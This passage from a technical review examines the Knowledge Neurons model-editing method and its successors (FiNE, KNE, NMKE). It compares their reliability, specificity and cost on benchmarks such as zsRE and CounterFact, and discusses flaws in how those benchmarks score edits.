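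To demonstrate the toolkit, Wang and colleagues edited LLaMA-2, a decoder-only model with 7 billion parameters, on zsRE. Their portability test uses questions that depend on the new fact. If an edit changes Watts Humphrey's university from Trinity College to the University of Michigan, the model should now place his student years in Ann Arbor and not in Dublin. The last column gives the time for ten edits on a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model:

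| Editor | Reliability | Generalization | Specificity | Portability | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KN | 28.95 | 28.43 | 65.43 | 37.18 | 425.64 |
| ROME | 92.45 | 87.04 | 99.63 | 57.47 | 187.90 |
| MEMIT | 92.94 | 85.97 | 99.49 | 60.64 | 169.28 |
| SERAC | 99.49 | 99.13 | 100.00 | 57.82 | 8.46 |
| GRACE | 99.22 | 0.43 | 100.00 | 56.87 | 142.68 |

SERAC and GRACE leave the original weights unchanged. SERAC sends questions about edited facts to a small separate model, and GRACE keeps a lookup table of replacement values for the model's internal states.

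Wang and colleagues suggest that KN may be better suited to smaller models, or to finding knowledge rather than editing it. Yet KN's highest zsRE reliability in these two papers, 28.95, was on LLaMA-2, the largest of the three models. On GPT-J, which is almost the same size and also decoder-only, KN scored 11.34. These scores show no decline with size.

### The missing score of the unedited model

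Wang and colleagues don't report LLaMA-2's score before editing, so it's unclear how much of the 28.95 is due to KN. EasyEdit evaluates the model before and after each edit, so rerunning the experiment gives the missing score, but the project's README also lists only the results after editing.

An unedited model scores 100 on specificity by definition, so KN changed about a third of the unrelated answers. On portability, an unedited model seems to score about 57. GRACE scored 56.87 even though almost none of its edits carried over to reworded questions, and SERAC scored 57.82 even though Wang and colleagues describe it as failing completely to spread the new fact to related questions. If a model can score about 57 without using the new fact, KN's score of 37.18 means its edits caused the model to miss questions it would otherwise have answered correctly.

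Reliability before editing is harder to estimate. GRACE's score of 0.43 on reworded questions suggests it may have been near zero, provided that GRACE left the model's answers to those questions unchanged. In that case, KN did write more than a quarter of the facts into the model.

The scoring method suggests a higher value. EasyEdit's original evaluation uses token-level teacher forcing, which feeds the model the correct answer token by token and checks each next token separately. If the correct answer is "University of Michigan" and it consists of three tokens, a model that would have answered "Trinity College" still gets one token right, because almost any model will predict "of" after "University". The formula in *Editing Large Language Models* does not give partial credit, but Yao and colleagues released their code through EasyEdit, so their scores may include some as well.

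Given these clues, KN's score of 28.95 could come mostly from successful edits or mostly from tokens that the unedited model would also have predicted. Partial credit can't explain the gap of more than 60 points between KN and ROME, since both were tested on the same questions and scored the same way.

### Running costs

KN took about 43 seconds per edit in this comparison, the slowest of the ten methods timed. The next slowest, PMET, took about half as long. At KN's rate, 10,000 edits would take roughly 118 hours. Wang and colleagues list KN as unable to edit facts in batches but capable of sequential editing, though they give no results for sequential editing.

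Yao and colleagues had measured a smaller gap on GPT-J. Ten KN edits took 225 seconds on CounterFact and 174 on zsRE, compared with 147 and 183 for ROME. T-Patcher, which trains a new neuron for each mistake and does not appear in the toolkit's timings, took far longer, about half an hour for ten edits. They noted that KN needs no preparation, whereas ROME and MEMIT must first collect statistics from Wikipedia text, which can take hours or days. KN could therefore finish sooner when making a handful of edits to a new model. This advantage disappears once someone has computed the statistics, because later edits can reuse them.

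KN is slow because it has to search for neurons, and the search takes longer in deeper models and for longer answers. It also uses more memory than ROME. For LLaMA-2 7B, EasyEdit's README lists 42 gigabytes for KN and 31 for ROME.

### What the code edits

The low scores could still come partly from the reimplementation. Yao and colleagues state that their KN follows Meng and colleagues' version with default settings, and they link to EleutherAI's repository. They cite the MEMIT paper, which contains no KN experiments, so they presumably mean the ROME paper. Since they released their code through EasyEdit, its KN module probably derives from the same code.

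They first describe the edit much as Meng and colleagues do, as adding scaled embedding vectors to the weights, but then say that the method amplifies the neurons "by doubling their activations". In the original work, doubling was only a probe, and it made the existing answer more probable. Doubling the neurons found for "Baku" as an edit would therefore make the model more confident that Azerbaijan's capital is Baku.

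Doubling alone could hardly have written nearly half of the CounterFact facts into T5-XL, so it can't have been KN's whole edit. More likely, the sentence mixes the probe into its description of the editing rule. If the code did both, though, the doubling would have worked against the new answer wherever the neurons supported the old one.

It is also unclear how many wordings of a fact the refinement step receives, a question the ROME paper left open. In *Rank-One Model Editing (ROME)*, an edit request contains one prompt template, a subject and a new answer, with no field for rewordings. EasyEdit's *KN* page also shows one prompt per fact. The toolkit accepts reworded prompts, but its documentation describes them as inputs for scoring generalization. Unless the KN module creates more wordings itself, refinement has only one prompt and can't remove neurons that have little to do with the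 fact. That would fit KN's low specificity on T5-XL and LLaMA-2, but the documented interfaces don't establish that it happened.

The original method also needs the old answer to compute attribution scores, but a ROME request doesn't have to include it. EasyEdit's general example includes the old answer (Illinois Institute of Technology, for Humphrey's university), but users can leave the field empty, and the example on the KN page omits it. The documentation does not explain which answer the program then uses to find the neurons. If it isn't the model's own answer, the program looks for neurons that support something else, and editing them may leave the old fact largely in place.

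The KN module seems to have received less care than the toolkit's main editors. Its documentation describes the function as applying MEND, evidently a leftover from another page. In April 2024 a user reported on EasyEdit's issue tracker that editing LLaMA-2 and GPT-2 XL with KN caused errors. The program crashed when it tried to restore the original weights, because the KN module had returned a function where the toolkit expected a table of saved weights. A crash like this stops an experiment rather than lowering its scores, so it can't explain the published results.

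### KnowEdit and later revisions

In January 2024 the toolkit's developers released KnowEdit, a benchmark of six datasets that covers inserting, changing and erasing knowledge. EasyEdit's README lists LLaMA-2 7B results on it for eight methods, including ROME, MEMIT and MEND. KN is not among them, and the README gives no reason. Either the amount of computation it needs or its weak zsRE scores would have been reason enough to leave it out.

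The KnowEdit results also show how much a specificity score depends on the questions chosen. On KnowEdit's version of zsRE, ROME's specificity is 53.67, compared with 99.63 in the toolkit's earlier test on the same model. KN's 65.43 comes from the earlier test, so comparing it with ROME's 53.67 would wrongly suggest that KN disturbs the model less than ROME does.

The developers revised several other methods during 2024. In March they added a new form of fine-tuning that trains one layer on the target answer alone. On KnowEdit's zsRE questions it succeeded in 99.98% of edits, against 53.93% for the older fine-tuning baseline, which the toolkit had taken from the ROME paper. A baseline's implementation can evidently change its score by more than 40 points. In November the developers announced that they had corrected errors in ROME and MEMIT, which improved the results of both methods. The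 release notes include no comparable revision of KN, and in 2026 EasyEdit's README still listed the KN scores from 2023.

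## Tests and successors of neuron-level editing, 2024 to 2026

KN picks a few neurons by integrated gradients, then writes the new fact by adding a fixed multiple of a word embedding to their value vectors. Either step could cause its low scores, and the benchmarks of 2022 and 2023 scored the two together. A better writing rule would help little if KN picks the wrong neurons, but if the rule itself is the problem, those neurons may still be a good place to edit. Since 2024, several teams have changed one step at a time.

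### Neurons for grammar

In *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) asked whether the neurons hold knowledge at all. They ran KN's search on grammar as well as facts, because a grammatical error is easier to define than a false fact. For example, "that horses" is the obvious wrong form of "those horses", while countless cities could serve as a false capital of Canada. They took their sentences from BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs that differ in one grammatical feature. The main experiment used BERT and 1,000 pairs in which "this", "that", "these" or "those" must agree with a noun. They put each of 283 determiner-noun combinations into all 1,000 sentences, which gave the refinement step far more contexts to compare than ParaRel provides for a fact.

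The search mostly returned the same two neurons. One in layer 9 appeared for every combination with "these" or "those", and one in layer 10 appeared for 93% of combinations with "this" and 75% with "that". Setting the layer 9 neuron to zero also made BERT less likely to predict other plural words, such as "both" and "several". It had the same effect on "scattered", which can precede a singular noun ("scattered rioting") but more often precedes a plural one. Niu and colleagues concluded that the neurons reflect which words tend to occur together, rather than a rule of grammar.

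The neurons identified for grammar and for facts were in the same top layers of BERT and were about equally consistent across prompts. This casts doubt on the name "knowledge neurons". A simpler explanation is that integrated gradients find neurons that favour a particular output word, whether that word is correct because of a fact or a grammatical rule.

Switching the neurons off rarely changed which determiner BERT ranked higher. The share of pairs in which it ranked the correct determiner higher fell from 100% to 94.8%, and on three related sets of sentences it fell by 2.0 to 2.7 percentage points. For factual edits, Niu and colleagues cited the low reliability scores from the 2023 survey and ran no new tests of the embedding rule. They argued that information is concentrated in these neurons but that the rest of the model determines the final output.

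Switching a neuron off is good evidence about where the decision comes from, but weaker evidence about where an edit could go, because it removes the neuron's contribution, whereas an edit adds a new one. Switching off a neuron may barely affect BERT's current answer, even though giving that neuron a strong enough value vector would change the answer.

Niu and colleagues also tested ROME, which wrote between 96.37% and 100% of the facts in GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-2 across three relations. It did much worse on two new criteria, symmetry and synonyms. After an edit that moved Canada's capital to Rome, GPT-2 XL still described Rome as the capital of Italy, though this test is a little harsh because Rome could be the capital of both. The synonym example is stronger evidence, since an edited GPT-2 XL recommended a lawyer for a toothache but still a dentist for tooth pain. The team concluded that ROME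 changes associations between particular words, and that editing feed-forward weights alone is not enough.

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase, Bansal and colleagues had already questioned the link between locating and editing. According to Niu and colleagues, Hase's team found that causal tracing results did not match the effects of ROME's edits, which casts doubt on using tracing to choose where to edit.

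### KN's neurons with a learned change

*Precise Localization of Memories* (2025) provides the most direct test of KN's two parts. It introduces an editor called FiNE, which, like KN, selects individual feed-forward neurons and adds a vector to the value of each, but chooses both the neurons and the vectors differently.

FiNE scores neuron i for each token t of the old answer:

$$c_i(t) = a_i\,(u_t \cdot v_i)$$

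Here a_i is the neuron's activation at the last token of the prompt, v_i is its value vector, and u_t is the vector for token t in the model's output layer. A neuron scores highly if it is active and its value vector points towards the old answer. The score needs no gradients, but it measures only the neuron's direct effect on the output. KN's attribution score also includes effects that pass through later layers. FiNE selects the five highest-scoring neurons for each token, excluding the last three layers, or about 20 neurons per fact.

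It then learns a vector z_i for each neuron by minimizing

$$L = -\log P(\text{new answer}) + \alpha L_{\mathrm{KL}} + \beta L_{\mathrm{pen}}$$

The second term penalizes changes in how the model predicts the words of the prompt, and the third discourages the model from repeating the new answer. Training runs for at most 50 steps and stops early if the new answer reaches a probability of 0.9.

Because the two editors change the same kind of weight, the FiNE team could apply the learned change to neurons that KN had selected. In a separate experiment, they applied it to random neurons. They used WikiData counterfact, a set of false facts from the KnowEdit benchmark. "Alias" in the table is the score when the prompt calls the subject by another name:

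| | GPT-J: success | GPT-J: alias | LLaMA-2: success | LLaMA-2: alias | LLaMA-3: success | LLaMA-3: alias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 21.5 | 21.7 | 27.0 | 27.8 | 23.1 | 23.1 |
| KN | 18.1 | 17.9 | 21.3 | 21.8 | 17.1 | 18.1 |
| KN's neurons, learned change | 66.6 | 48.2 | 84.6 | 77.1 | 61.9 | 55.8 |
| Random neurons, learned change | 85.6 | 60.8 | 98.9 | 73.9 | 100.0 | 79.0 |
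| FiNE | 99.8 | 90.6 | 99.9 | 89.8 | 100.0 | 89.6 |
| ROME | 99.2 | 74.1 | 98.7 | 72.2 | 99.4 | 74.6 |

Replacing KN's embedding rule while keeping its neurons raised its success by 45 to 63 points, so the rule is a major cause of KN's failure on these models. Switching to FiNE's neurons as well added another 15 to 38 points. The comparison does not include the embedding rule applied to FiNE's neurons, so it is unclear whether better neurons could have made KN succeed without any training.

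KN's neurons also look like a poor choice, since random ones gave a higher success rate on all three models. But the comparison may be unfair to KN, because fewer neurons give the training fewer weights to adjust. KN's original procedure kept about four neurons, while the random sets presumably matched FiNE's usual 20 or so.

The success of edits to random neurons contrasts with Dai and colleagues' experiment on BERT, in which every such edit failed. They added a vector of fixed size, whereas a learned vector can grow until it has the desired effect. With a learned vector, editing almost any neurons is enough if the only goal is to change the answer to one prompt.

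The choice of neurons matters more when the wording changes. FiNE scored 11 to 30 points higher on aliases than editing random neurons did, even on LLaMA-3, where both methods wrote every fact. Locating neurons can therefore help an edit generalize. ROME depended less on its locating step. Removing that step lowered ROME's success on GPT-J only from 99.2% to 96.2%, and its alias score from 74.1% to 68.6%.

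### The score of the unedited model

The FiNE experiments also include the pre-edit scores that EasyEdit's 2023 comparison lacked. On zsRE, KN lowered LLaMA-2's score from 40.6% to 24.0%, GPT-J's from 28.1% to 23.6%, and LLaMA-3's from 31.8% to 28.6%. LLaMA-2 would therefore probably have achieved most of KN's 2023 score of 28.95% without any edit. KnowEdit uses its own version of zsRE, so the two tests are not identical.

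Unedited models also scored above 20% on WikiData counterfact, although they should rarely produce a specific false answer. Partial credit for matching tokens would explain this. The team ran its experiments in EasyEdit, so the 66.6% score for applying a learned change to KN's neurons doesn't necessarily mean that the method successfully edited two thirds of the facts.

### Neurons for a fact or for a word

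FiNE's gains do not fully confirm the idea that a few neurons store a fact. One example edit changes the citizenship of the actress Pooja Hegde from India to Terengganu. The highest-scoring neuron in GPT-J favours the tokens "Delhi", "Bhar", "Gujarat", "Laksh" and "Mumbai". It seems to promote words associated with India, and nothing in the example ties it to Hegde.

An edit to such a neuron might also change the citizenship the model gives for other Indians. KnowEdit would rarely detect this, because its specificity prompts nearly always keep the subject and change the relation. Only 0.9% of those for WikiData counterfact use a different subject. On GPT-J, FiNE scored 84.2% for relation specificity, against 37.4% for ROME. ROME uses the subject as its key, so questions about other properties of the same subject are especially hard for it. For example, after ROME changed the actress Jean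 Smart's occupation to cello teacher, LLaMA-2 gave her birthplace as the Czech Republic. After the same edit with FiNE, it gave Seattle. CounterFact's neighbourhood prompts, which change the subject, would be a harder test for FiNE.

In *Knowledge Editing for Large Language Model with Knowledge Neuronal Ensemble*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2024) introduced KNE, an editor that locates the weights to edit by a method closer to KN's. KNE computes gradient attribution scores across all layers and sums them over the tokens of the answer. It then trains only the highest-scoring part of each weight matrix on the new facts.

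On WikiData counterfact, KNE succeeded in 99.02% of edits to LLaMA-2-7B-chat, compared with 83.21% for ROME and 83.41% for MEMIT. On zsRE, KNE's success rate was 97.75% against ROME's 96.57%, and its specificity was 76.85% against 27.14%. On WikiData recent, KNE again had the highest success rate, but its specificity was 37.58%, below ROME's 66.2%. The WikiData counterfact results may overstate KNE's advantage, because ROME scored 98.7% on the same dataset in the FiNE experiments with LLaMA-2.

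These results show that gradient attribution can be part of a successful editor, but Li and colleagues do not compare KNE with KN or with a random selection. KNE also changes about 1% of the model's parameters, or roughly 70 million weights in a 7-billion-parameter model, while ROME changes about 45 million in LLaMA-2 and FiNE about 97,000. Because KNE trains so many weights, its success is hard to credit to precise locating.

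In another experiment, Li and colleagues located neurons for only 200 facts, about a quarter of the dataset. Editing worked about as well as when they located neurons for every fact, and specificity was better. They suggest that models store similar facts in similar places. The result also means that an editor can use neurons found for one fact to write another, which fits poorly with Dai and colleagues' hypothesis that each fact has its own small set of neurons.

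### Neuron masks and long sequences of edits

In *Edit Less, Achieve More*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2025) select neurons to limit damage when edits accumulate. Their editor, NMKE, starts from AlphaEdit, a descendant of MEMIT that projects each update to disturb existing knowledge less. NMKE calculates AlphaEdit's update for a layer, then blocks the parts that would change unselected neurons.

To choose the neurons, it amplifies each neuron's contribution s_i and measures how much the probability of the target token y rises:

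$$\mathrm{Imp}_i = \log p(y \mid x + \lambda s_i) - \log p(y \mid x)$$

NMKE scores neurons on a batch of prompts and selects two groups. "Knowledge-general" neurons score positively on many prompts, while "knowledge-specific" neurons score very high on at least one. The size of each group depends on how evenly the scores are spread. In one experiment, the general group made up 30% to 40% of a layer's neurons and the specific group 20% to 30%, with some overlap, so NMKE is sparse only compared with editors that change a whole layer.

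The general neurons are important to the whole model. When the team switched off the ten strongest in LLaMA-2, accuracy on college biology questions fell from 37.5% to 4.17%, and the model began to produce brackets and corrupted symbols. This suggests that KN could wrongly select general neurons as knowledge neurons. A neuron that supports almost every prompt would score highly in every wording of a fact, so it would pass KN's refinement step. Only the filter for widely shared neurons would remove it, and EleutherAI's example code skips that filter.

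Liu and colleagues included KN when they edited LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct one fact after another without restoring the weights. The table gives reliability in percent:

| Editor | zsRE: 10 edits | zsRE: 100 | zsRE: 2,000 | CounterFact: 10 edits | CounterFact: 100 | CounterFact: 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KN | 14 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| ROME | 96 | 10 | 1 | 90 | 23 | 0 |
| MEMIT | 98 | 6 | 3 | 98 | 8 | 0 |
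| AlphaEdit | 99 | 99 | 32 | 100 | 99 | 22 |
| NMKE | 93 | 95 | 94 | 92 | 97 | 98 |

KN's reliability was low from the start, but its drop in specificity shows that the damage built up over successive edits. On zsRE, specificity fell from 66% after ten edits to zero after 100. On CounterFact, it was still 66% after 500 edits and reached zero by 1,000. ROME and MEMIT also collapsed over long sequences, but they still worked at ten edits, when KN had already failed.

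The difference between NMKE and AlphaEdit is good evidence that restricting an update to some of the neurons helps over long sequences of edits. Liu and colleagues also tested a variant that scaled each neuron's change by its score instead of completely blocking changes to low-scoring neurons. After 2,000 zsRE edits, its reliability was 72% and its specificity only 19%, so leaving many neurons unchanged seems to matter. It is less clear whether the choice of neurons matters, because a random mask of the same size might also limit the damage.

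Like KN, NMKE analyzes individual neurons, but it departs from most of the original hypothesis. It selects thousands of neurons per layer and computes the new weights with AlphaEdit's method.

### Integrated gradients in other tasks

The FiNE results don't show whether integrated gradients are themselves unreliable or whether KN selects too few neurons with them. In *Faithfulness to Refusal*, Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026) tested integrated gradients on five LLaMA, Qwen and Gemma models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. They scored the rows of each model's weight matrices, then measured how much worse the model became at predicting text when they set the lowest-scoring rows to zero and, in a second test, the highest-scoring rows. A good selector should cause little damage in the first test and a great deal in the second.

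On LLaMA-3.1-8B, removing the 30% of rows that integrated gradients ranked lowest gave a perplexity of 97.8, while removing the highest-ranked 30% gave about 1.4 million. When rows were ranked by average activation instead, removing the lowest-ranked 30% gave a perplexity of 139,874. Integrated gradients can therefore separate important from unimportant parts of a large model, at least in groups this large. However, these rows are not the same units as KN's neurons, and the test measured general language ability rather than knowledge of facts.

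Their second experiment tested the refusal of harmful requests. Zeroing the selected rows made models refuse requests about hate and crime, while zeroing random rows from the same layers had little effect. Integrated gradients and another attribution method, LRP, picked largely different rows, yet both sets worked. The team concluded that a successful selection shows only that those rows are sufficient, and that other sets can be sufficient too. If the same is true of facts, successfully editing a fact by changing a few neurons wouldn't show that the model stores the fact there.

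Eswar and colleagues also found that consistency is a poor indicator of importance. Average activation ranked the rows almost identically with 8 and with 128 text samples, but its rankings were among the least accurate. KN's refinement step relies on a related kind of consistency when it keeps neurons that recur across wordings, but those neurons don't necessarily control the fact.

### Scores without the correct answer's tokens

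All these comparisons depend on how a benchmark measures whether an edit worked. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) argue that the usual procedure greatly overestimates success. It uses teacher forcing, which replaces a wrong first word with the correct one before the model predicts the next, whereas in ordinary use the model must continue from its own mistake. It also cuts the output to the length of the correct answer, which hides any errors that follow.

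The team compared this procedure with a more realistic one. The model received instructions along with the question, generated its own answer, and stopped by itself, and another language model judged whether the answer was correct. These are the reliability scores for LLaMA-2-7B-chat, in percent:

| Editor | zsRE: usual test | zsRE: realistic test | CounterFact: usual test | CounterFact: realistic test |
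|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 96.4 | 74.1 | 99.6 | 83.6 |
| MEMIT | 95.0 | 68.5 | 99.7 | 79.7 |
| MEND | 96.7 | 28.8 | 99.7 | 47.8 |
| WISE | 99.9 | 13.9 | 99.9 | 52.1 |
| GRACE | 98.6 | 3.3 | 99.8 | 1.3 |

WISE, like GRACE, stores edits in an added memory. Their scores fell so far mainly because the edited models gave the correct answer and then continued with false information. Across all the editors and three models, average reliability on zsRE fell from 95.6% to 43.8%. This drop reflects four changes to the test, and Yang, Sun and colleagues say the changes involving teacher forcing and the shortened output contributed most. Adding instructions alone had a smaller effect on most editors. On LLaMA-3-8B, it lowered ROME's score from 98.5% to 93.0%, but GRACE's fell from 99.8% to 41.2%.

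KN was not among the six editors in this study, but its older EasyEdit scores would probably be lower on the realistic test. Much of KN's score seems to be partial credit that an unedited model also gets, and a judge that marks whole answers right or wrong would remove it. KN would hardly gain ground on ROME, since ROME kept about three quarters of its zsRE score. Partial credit did not affect the 2022 CounterFact result, because that test gave no credit for matching tokens. EasyEdit added the realistic evaluation in March 2025.

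The same caution applies to results for the newer editors. Liu and colleagues took their metrics from the EasyEdit and WISE papers, so NMKE's score of 94% after 2,000 edits may also be too high. In Yang, Sun and colleagues' own test, average success fell to about 10% after 1,000 sequential edits.

### KN in recent comparisons

KN has become an optional baseline. *The Mirage of Model Editing* describes it as a locate-then-edit method but tests ROME and MEMIT from that family instead. Li and colleagues built KNE on KN's attribution method, yet compared KNE only with ROME, MEMIT and three kinds of fine-tuning. The papers on FiNE and NMKE, two editors that also select neurons, still include KN in their comparisons.

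The later journal version of *FiNE*, by Yang, Pan and colleagues, adds two newer models. On WikiData counterfact, KN scored 19.9% on Qwen2.5-3B and 18.3% on Qwen3-14B, below the unedited models' 20.5% and 22.8%. ROME scored 94.3% and 97.2%. KN was no more useful on the smaller model than on the larger one, which weakens the 2023 suggestion that KN suits smaller models, at least down to 3 billion parameters.

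Some research now studies sequences of edits far longer than KN can handle. In *More Edits, More Stable*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied why the editors RLEdit and UltraEdit remain effective through 20,000 edits. They traced this to a step that rescales each update using running statistics from earlier edits, and found that early edits can make later ones more successful. The editors they analyzed update whole weight matrices and do not search for the neurons associated with each fact.
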